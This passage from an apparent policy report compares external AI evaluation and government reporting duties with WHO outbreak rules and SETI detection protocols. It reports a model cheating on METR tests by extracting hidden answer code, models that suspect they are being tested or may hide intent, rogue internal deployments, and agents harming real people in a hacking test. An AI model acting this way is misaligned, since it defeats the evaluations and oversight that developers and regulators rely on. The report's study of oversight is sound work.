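| Model with safeguards reduced or removed | What a thief, or someone who got round the safeguards, could do with it | Whether the test brought out the model's full ability |
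| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote about cheating or being tested | Anything it did not write down |
| Internal data | How the developer trained, used and monitored the model | What the developer left out |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts match the company's | What the interviewees did not know or would not say |

Safeguards can make a capable model look incapable, because a refusal and a failure both score zero. Models are also harder to compare when developers give outside testers different levels of access. In one set of tests on four models, UK AISI could read the full reasoning of the three made by Anthropic but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

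METR (2026) had unusually good access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

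The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. An outsider who saw only a final score would not have known that the choice mattered.

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. METR was independent, but its conclusion relied partly on those test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

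### The evaluators and their terms

METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though companies give it free use of their models. UK AISI is among its funders, so the two are not entirely separate. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has acknowledged that METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives". It also competes with AI companies for staff.

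Confidentiality terms limit METR's independence more than money does. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Both sides understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

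METR had obtained better terms earlier in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments very hard to shut down.

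The companies had no right to approve that report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without the public knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its information. This allows selective reporting, because a reader can't tell whether another company started the process, disliked what METR found and left.

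The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so taxpayers fund it and it doesn't have to please donors or customers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

That weakness became obvious in the autumn. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. By 11 October, the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The institute was soon testing unreleased models again, including the version of Claude Mythos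 5.2 that often suspected it was being tested. But its access had depended on the consent of a foreign government as well as the developers. Even so, the institute told developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so all five major American developers were now taking part in voluntary testing before release, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and its staff can test them in classified settings. By the time of the May agreements, it had completed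 more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

This kind of access serves the government very well but gives the public little. The center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the center clears a model, outsiders can't check the center's evidence or how free it was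 to disagree.

### The 2025 pilot review

METR had tried a different kind of check in 2025, on Anthropic's report about "sabotage risk". Anthropic used the term for the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft and the redacted version it proposed to publish. Anthropic later added a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could compare the two versions, which no other outsider could do, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that the redactions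 were fairly small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. They included that nobody had trained the model to underperform silently, that METR knew of every unusual ability the model had, and that nobody had rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. If a developer punishes a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may stop writing about it without behaving any better.

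Anthropic first answered that any such pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR, an outside organization, asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company, which seems to have misunderstood its own training, revised parts of its report.

To check for misleading answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses. The company invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although the argument for low risk relied partly on the models being similar.

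METR agreed with the main conclusion but still objected, among other things, that Opus 4 might hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested had not distorted the results. An earlier draft of the review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

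When it announced the review, METR said that it had taken many claims on trust and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". The record supports that warning, since Anthropic chose most of the evidence, ran the tests and knew which answers METR could not check. The reviewers were different people with largely different interests, but they used Anthropic's instruments and mostly its methods. The review was closer to refereeing a scientific paper than to repeating the experiment. A referee can find an honest mistake, as METR did, but will often miss invented data.

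METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's evidence on the automation of research, noted a substantial reliance on non-public material. In its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Use by millions of people is an independent check, but it is only available after release.

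### Leaks, delay and goodwill

Developers worry that any outsider who sees an unreleased model could leak its secrets. METR (2026) refers to these models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes. It rehearses answers to awkward questions with new staff and logs any slips. Leaks are still possible. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

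Evaluators can reduce the risk by working inside the company. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and in the autumn METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. The evaluators found new weaknesses in both exercises. The method was also new, because the outsiders attacked the systems themselves and did not have to rely on the companies' descriptions.

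Outside testing can also cause harm directly. UK AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Developers are entitled to ask an evaluator for the same precautions they would take themselves.

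Delay is a stronger objection when a company is about to release a model. The pilot review took nearly ten weeks and started after Opus 4 was already on sale. But a developer can add safeguards on weak evidence and let outsiders check the claim afterwards. Evaluators can also assess a company at regular intervals, as METR did in the four-company study, so that most of the slow work is finished before any particular release. The Berlin group needed only days to build its coronavirus test because it didn't have to negotiate for the sequence.

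The hardest problem to solve is that outside evaluators depend on companies' goodwill. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the four-company study and made METR slower to challenge redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A company that dislikes its evaluator can find another or do without, and the evaluator then loses the access it needs for most of its work.

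METR replies that voluntary trials let both sides work out what a good assessment involves without the friction of formal oversight. This is a good defence of a trial, and the four-company study did give METR more editorial freedom than its previous arrangements. But METR did not have the same freedom in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June, which OpenAI had to approve. The defence will also be weaker when a finding could prevent an important release, because the company will then have much more reason to use any right to leave quietly.

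## Telling the authorities: who, when and on what evidence

METR can publish its disagreement with an AI company, but it can't make the company do anything. Governments can force a company to act if they hear of a danger in time. Astronomers can wait to report a signal until they have confirmed it, and their code then asks them to inform the United Nations. Health officials and AI developers may have to report while the evidence is still weak.

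### From a clinic to Geneva

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), health workers who see more illness or death than they would expect for the place and season report it immediately to the level above them. Provincial officials check the report and pass it on if it looks urgent. The national government should then be able to assess it within 48 hours. If the answers to Annex 2's four questions require it, the country's IHR focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, notifies WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. A ministry that keeps to these limits takes at most three days from first hearing of an outbreak to notifying WHO. For the earlier stages the only time limit is "immediately", and a remote clinic without a laboratory can lose weeks at those stages.

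A government that lacks the information to answer the questions should still consult WHO in confidence. The 2024 amendments changed the wording from "may" to "should", as the European Commission's marked-up copy shows.

WHO can take up a press report, a rumour or a message from another country without waiting for the government concerned to report, but before acting on it WHO must ask that government to verify it. The state then has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply whatever information it has. WHO also offers to help assess the risk. If the state declines the offer and the danger is large enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows; here too, the old text said "may". A state that doesn't comply faces no penalty. The amendments created a committee of member states to oversee the rules, but described its work as "non-punitive".

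WHO offers governments some secrecy in return for early reports. It doesn't normally make the information a state reports generally available to other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found that local control is likely to fail. It can also share the information if travel or trade calls for immediate controls. Governments would report less often if they expected their neighbours to close their borders immediately after every report. But the secrecy means that neighbours may learn of an outbreak later than they would like.

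The Director-General consults the affected state before declaring an international emergency (PHEIC). If the two can't agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which should include at least one nominated by the state. The state may argue its case to the committee but can't have the meeting postponed, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The state can delay a declaration, mostly by withholding information, but can't veto it.

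Since 19 September 2025, a Director-General who declares a PHEIC has also had to decide whether it is a "pandemic emergency". The definition covers a high risk of wide spread as well as actual spread, so the Director-General could declare one before a pandemic begins. The new level serves mainly as a stronger warning. It adds few legal duties, because WHO's new obligations on access to vaccines and medicines begin with an ordinary PHEIC. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments that created the new level, and its legal effect on them is unclear.

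### COVID-19, from the first reports to the alarm

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 24–27 December 2019 | A Wuhan hospital sent a patient's sample to a commercial laboratory, which found signs of a new coronavirus. A doctor at another hospital reported a cluster of odd pneumonias. | The hospitals, the laboratory, local health officials |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission told hospitals to look for similar cases. The notices leaked online. | City officials, doctors, some of the public |
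| 31 December | The commission announced 27 cases, seven of them severe, and said it had no clear evidence of spread between people. | The public and WHO |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asked China to verify the reports. | Chinese authorities |
| 3 January | China replied, reporting 44 cases. | WHO |
| 5 January | WHO alerted all its members and published a notice. | Governments and the public |
| 11–16 January | Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 while Thailand and then Japan found cases. | The public |
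| 14 January | China's health leadership warned provincial officials in private that the situation was grave. | Provincial officials |
| 20–21 January | China, and then WHO, said that the virus was spreading between people. | The public |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee met and split. WHO declared no emergency. | The public |
| 30 January | The committee met again and WHO declared a PHEIC. | The public |

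WHO learned of the outbreak without being notified. According to Medical Xpress (2021), its China office found the commission's announcement on a website, and its epidemic intelligence staff saw a media report on ProMED, a service that circulates outbreak news. WHO's power to use unofficial sources therefore worked as its designers had hoped, but its power to demand verification worked less well, since China took two days to send information due in one.

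Those early delays were short, but a longer one followed in mid-January. Officials in Beijing were treating the outbreak as a grave threat, while the published count of 41 cases suggested that it had stopped growing. Wuhan was counting only patients who met a narrow case definition and had tested positive, and it had few tests. Readers abroad who trusted the count had good reason to relax. WHO said on 14 January that limited spread between people was possible, but didn't say it was clearly happening until 21 January, after WHO staff had visited Wuhan.

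When the Emergency Committee met on 22 January, China had more than 500 confirmed cases and several other countries had found the virus in travellers. The members were divided, and remained so when they met again the next day. They agreed that the situation was urgent and that they should reconvene within days. But several thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC, given its "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert.

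A yes-or-no alarm leaves out most of what a divided committee knows. If one member thinks an emergency is 45 per cent likely, another thinks it is 55 per cent likely, and both would act at 50, they vote on opposite sides although they hardly disagree. Outsiders then hear only that WHO has not declared an emergency, which sounds much more like "there is no emergency" than "half of us would declare one today". By 30 January China had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly 14 times as many as at the first meeting, though some of the increase came from better testing.

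The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had asked for, reviewed these events in 2021. Its report, *COVID-19*, found that too much time passed between the first reports and the PHEIC, and the panel thought WHO could have declared one at the first meeting. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's verdict that the alert system was "too slow—and too meek".

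The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 a lost month because many governments did little even after WHO had declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alarm. Those governments probably would not have acted decisively if the declaration had come eight days sooner. An earlier declaration would have helped mainly in countries that were ready to respond.

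After both Ebola and COVID-19, WHO's members could have acted on the request for an intermediate level. In the negotiations that led to the 2024 amendments, they considered an "early action alert" for events short of a PHEIC but rejected it, and instead added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. A committee facing the evidence of 22 January 2020 would still have to start by deciding whether or not the event was a PHEIC.

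### Ebola, 2026

The most recent PHEIC came much faster. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a mining district in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). A response team investigated on 13 May. On 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a relatively rare cause of Ebola disease for which no approved vaccine or treatment exists. Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller the same day and a second, apparently unconnected case the next day.

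The Director-General declared a PHEIC on 17 May, two days after the laboratory result. In 2014 the gap was more than four months. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the committee, according to remarks WHO (2026) published on 20 May. The IHR allow this when the affected states agree, but also list the committee's advice among the factors a Director-General must consider. The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, as WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records.

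The evidence on 17 May was far from complete. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO listed only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in the Congo, alongside 246 suspected ones, and acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had caught the virus and how far it had spread. WHO treated these gaps as a reason for alarm. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two infected travellers had turned up in Uganda's capital within a day of each other, which would be unlikely if the outbreak were small. The statement originally included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test on that patient was negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day with a note showing the old wording. The declaration didn't depend on that case, so the mistake did little to weaken it.

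Most of the delay had come earlier. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit, and all were negative because the kit can't detect this species of the virus. WHO describes a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, though the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. The true gap was probably longer than either figure. According to Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (2026), the Red Cross believes that three of its volunteers caught the virus while handling a body on 27 March, seven weeks before laboratory confirmation. The person who had died must have caught it even earlier. By the time of the official notification on 8 May, reports of about 50 deaths were circulating on social media.

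WHO itself waited ten days, from the alert to the confirmed result, before saying anything in public (Think Global Health, 2026). In 2024 it published a bulletin on the deaths in Panzi after nine days, without knowing the cause, so waiting for a laboratory result this time added little delay. But the Panzi bulletin shows that WHO can warn people about an illness it hasn't identified.

The fast declaration didn't contain the outbreak. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and the Director-General extended the PHEIC the next day. WHO calls insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. A prompt alarm can bring money and staff to a region, but insecurity can still keep staff from reaching patients.

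### What AI developers have to report

Inside an AI company, testers report to a safety team, which reports to the few executives who decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Companies have mostly treated informing a government as optional. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than the basic protections. In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google said it "aimed" to share information with governments if a model reached a critical threshold and posed a serious risk that safeguards had not dealt with.

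Legislators have since made some reporting compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Most of the large American developers have signed it, but Meta refused.

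| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable public authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| California, internal use | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same office | Exempt from public-records requests |
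| New York, incidents | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |
| EU AI Act, incidents | A "serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the Code says 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
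| EU AI Act, size | A model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, or will | Two weeks | The Commission | The Commission publishes a list of such models |
| EU Code of Practice | Putting a model with systemic risk on the European market | Normally before release | The AI Office | The full report stays private; the developer publishes a summary if necessary |

No federal statute in the United States imposes a comparable duty. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the arrangements that replaced it are voluntary. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws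 in court.

### An incident is not a capability

Most of these duties concern incidents, in which something has already gone wrong. California defines four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: a stolen or altered model that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does so, and a catastrophe that has begun to happen. The fourth requires no harm, only that a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is where developers are most likely to see it.

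Crossing a capability threshold is different because nobody has been harmed, and the model may be on the company's own servers with good safeguards. None of these laws requires a developer to tell a government promptly that a model has crossed a threshold.

Some rules come close to requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities when they find them. The EU requires notice within two weeks when a model crosses a threshold of computing power, but computing power is an indirect guide to what a model can do. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must describe a model's dangerous capabilities to the AI Office and update the description if they learn something that undermines it, but this duty begins when the model is released. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and their quarterly summaries on internal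 use may reveal a capability earlier. Developers also set their own capability thresholds.

Suppose a Californian company concludes on 10 January that its unreleased model can replace a scarce specialist in a project to make a new biological weapon. No theft, injury or deception has occurred, so the company has no incident to report. It sent its last quarterly summary at the end of December, and the next is due at the end of March. That summary has to cover the risks from the company's own use of the model, which may well be low even though the risk from releasing or losing the model would be enormous. The AI Office may hear nothing specific until the company prepares a European release. By contrast, an official with nine unexplained cases of pneumonia in a border town would have notified WHO within a day of assessing them.

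Legislators had reasons to base the duty to report on incidents. An outsider can usually establish whether someone died or a model was stolen, but not so easily whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. A duty that depends on a test result also gives a company a reason to test less or to leave its conclusions vague. And spies would very much want a government file describing what each unreleased model can do. But vague wording needn't rule out a duty to report, as Annex 2 shows.

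The EU has something like WHO's power to act on unofficial reports. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and, if these don't settle the question, access to the model for its own tests.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

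*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) sets out the fullest plan for reporting capabilities themselves. The idea comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, and the two agree how long the maker has to repair it before the researcher publishes. O'Brien and colleagues would do the same for "dual-use" capabilities, which they define by their potential for serious harm, though such capabilities may also help people defend themselves.

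The plan has three roles. "Finders" discover a capability; they may be the developer's staff, outside evaluators or independent researchers. They report to a "coordinator", a clearing house inside the US government, which sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", who act before the news becomes public. For example, a government agency might secure a power grid, or a company that rents out computing power might tighten its checks on customers. Some reporting would be compulsory and some voluntary.

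In one of their two worked examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks and works with the government to use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, someone makes an openly available biological design tool meaningfully better at designing pathogens, and the reports let governments follow progress and gradually prepare countermeasures.

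The first example is more convincing. A software maker can repair a flaw in days or weeks, so a month's private warning is very useful. Nobody can repair the human body's vulnerability to a new virus in a month. The government also can't control when attackers learn of a tool once it is openly available. Early reports would still help the government decide which vaccines and tests to pay for, but that is closer to ordinary intelligence work than to coordinated disclosure.

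O'Brien and colleagues assume that tests for dangerous capabilities exist and will improve, but many of the experts they interviewed complained that definitions of those capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, a company that fears punishment for silence may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one that isn't sure the law protects a particular report may say nothing. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers and agencies agree on common language for describing and ranking reports, which would be worth having even without the clearing house.

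Congress has not created the coordinator. The compulsory reporting that the plan hoped to strengthen ended when Biden's executive order was revoked, seven months after the plan came out. Parts of it survive in voluntary form. The Commerce Department's testing centre examines unreleased models and can bring in other agencies, and members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and worrying capabilities.

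Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came closest to the plan in practice. The restricted release gave defenders a head start over attackers, much as in the first worked example. But Anthropic did the coordinator's job itself, choosing which defenders to tell, when, and how long the head start should last. A hospital or a foreign government that Anthropic left out had no public body to ask.

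### Staff who report when their employer does not

All these rules rely on the organisation that holds the evidence to report it. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about patients with what looked like SARS. The police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours. He caught the virus at work and died in February. The IHR offered him no protection. They let WHO keep an unofficial source's identity from the government concerned, but only where this is "duly justified".

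An AI researcher who reports a danger is unlikely to face police action, but may lose a job, valuable shares, or both. In 2024 it became known that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after public criticism.

General whistleblower laws offer limited help because they mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, and training a dangerously capable model is not illegal. Since August 2026, the EU's protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous tips. But an employee may not qualify for protection if their company has obeyed the Act and still built something alarming.

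SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

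The protection is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover an engineer on another team who comes across a hidden test result, or contractors and outside evaluators, who may also have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Journalists are not on the list of people an employee may tell.

Employees also need to know where to report their concerns. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagined a company whose new model greatly speeds up AI research. Some staff think the model threatens national security, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues proposed a government hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations.

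The interviews are the most promising of these because they don't require anyone to be brave enough to make the first call. If an official talks to 30 people at a company every few months, no single conversation marks anyone out as an informer. METR relied largely on volunteers at Anthropic in 2025 and completed one interview before publishing, which suggests that few people will come forward. Officials would therefore need to choose whom to interview.

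An employee who sends a tip may have seen only part of the evidence, or colleagues may have rejected the concern for good reasons, so whoever receives the tip has to be able to check it. The European Commission can demand documents and access to an AI model, but California's law gives the attorney general no comparable right to test one.

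## Announcing a claim and stating how certain it is

An official who receives a private warning can ask for more evidence before acting, but members of the public usually have to rely on what the people making the claim choose to tell them. Most hear the claim from a journalist who relies on the same people.

### The 2026 rules for SETI

The Declaration of Principles that the International Academy of Astronautics issued in June 2026 doesn't require discoverers to disclose their checks before they have confirmed a detection. Once they have confirmed it, they should report it promptly and fully to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They should also produce a peer-reviewed report with the data, analysis and conclusions. The declaration doesn't specify whether they must wait for peer review before announcing anything. Peer review often takes months,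 so reporting promptly would probably mean announcing the detection before the review is finished.

Other rules deal with candidates that become public early. Scientists should label speculation as speculation. If a candidate they reported turns out not to be extraterrestrial, they should correct the record quickly and clearly. Researchers may decline to talk to the media, as long as they try to ensure their institution keeps people informed. Institutions should protect their researchers' safety and careers. The International Academy of Astronautics press release (2026) mentions harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

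The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) mainly set out who should be told of a detection and in what order. The shorter 2010 version, which appears in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, dropped most of that guidance.

| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
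| Before confirmation | No public announcement until the evidence proves credible or not | No duty to disclose checks, and no "premature disclosures" | No duty to disclose checks, but updates may be necessary to dispel rumours |
| Who hears before the public | Other parties to the declaration; the discoverer's national authorities | Nobody specified | Nobody specified |
| First public announcement | The discoverer's "privilege" | Not mentioned | The discoverers or their institution should have the opportunity |
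| Grading a candidate | Not mentioned | The Rio Scale or an equivalent | Unspecified "tools in science communication" |
| A reported candidate that fails | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Prompt, clear correction |
| Protection of researchers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The institution's responsibility |

If news of a candidate detection leaked, the 2010 rules put the team in an awkward position because it had to answer journalists honestly while avoiding premature disclosure. The new wording lets the team explain what it is doing. Michael Garrett, who led the redrafting, says in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (Cooper, 2026) that even a small group finds it "quite difficult" to keep such a discovery secret.

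The duty to correct is probably the most useful addition. Astronomy's *The real disclosure day* (2026) points out that scientists now have to tell people when something isn't aliens as well as when it is. The duty covers only candidates that somebody has already reported, which is sensible because a search may discard millions of signals.

### Two scales for grading a claim

The Rio Scale, which the 2010 text recommended, takes its name from the conference in Rio de Janeiro where the astronomers Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed it in 2000. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, revised it because SETI researchers had largely stopped using it and it tended to score signals too highly. The revised scale runs from 0 to 10:

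*R = Q × δ*

*Q* measures how much the discovery would matter if it were real. It depends on how far away the source is, whether people could communicate with it, and whether the senders know about humanity. The other factor, *δ*, is the probability that the signal really is alien. To estimate it, the user fills in a questionnaire that gives three scores of up to 10 each. *A* reflects how certain it is that something happened and how easily others can study it, *B* how certain it is that the instrument didn't cause it, and *C* how certain it is that the cause is neither natural nor human. Then:

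*J = A + B + C − 20*

*δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)*

A *J* of 10 means the signal is certainly alien, and the probability falls by a factor of ten for every two points below that. So 8 means a 10 per cent chance, and 6 means 1 per cent.

Sheikh and colleagues scored BLC1, the signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, after they had traced it to human interference. They gave it 6 for *A*, 8 for *B* and 1 for *C*. This makes *J* equal to −5, which they reported as 0, the bottom of the scale. At *J* = 0, *δ* is 10⁻⁵, or 0.00001. They put *Q* at 7, which is what the questionnaire gives for a source as close as the nearest star (3 points) that people could answer within 20 years (3) and that might know about humanity (1). The result is:

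*R = 7 × 0.00001 = 0.00007*

That score rounds to 0. Sheikh and colleagues complained that the scale gave little information about signals like BLC1, and suggested a new scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

The complaint is fair, because BLC1 would have scored almost as low even when it looked most promising. If experts had given it 8, 9 and 4 before the team found the look-alike signals, *J* would have been 1 and *R* about 0.0002. Even a signal with a 10 per cent chance of being alien, which would be the most important candidate in the history of the field, could score no more than 1, which the scale labels "insignificant". The same signal would have a *J* of 8, meaning specialist media should probably cover it. *J* is already logarithmic, so publishing it next to *R* would solve most of the problem. Forgan and colleagues recommend publishing all the components, updating them as evidence comes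 in, and including a score from at least one outside team.

Astrobiologists, who look for life of any kind, have a different scale. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale as a starting point for discussion. James Green was NASA's chief scientist at the time. The scale has seven steps:

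| Level | What scientists have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detected something that life is known to produce |
| 2 | Ruled out contamination |
| 3 | Shown that life could have produced it in that environment |
| 4 | Shown that every known non-biological source is implausible there |
| 5 | Detected a second, independent sign of life |
| 6 | Ruled out the alternatives that other scientists proposed after the announcement |
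| 7 | Predicted how life there would behave and confirmed it with new observations |

The CoLD scale records which checks a claim has passed but doesn't give a probability that the claim is true. Green and colleagues expected many claims to stop partway up, and some to move down again, and wanted the public to see both as normal. No team can take a claim to the top of the scale alone, because other scientists have to propose alternative explanations first.

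A reader could still take "level 3 of 7" to mean a chance of about 40 per cent. *Life on the Edge* (2025) warns against confusing confidence that scientists have detected a gas with confidence that they have detected life. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found such scales useful but thought it would be hard to get everyone to adopt the same one. They preferred five questions from the *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022), the first of which is whether the signal is authentic.

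### K2-18b, from three sigma to the headlines

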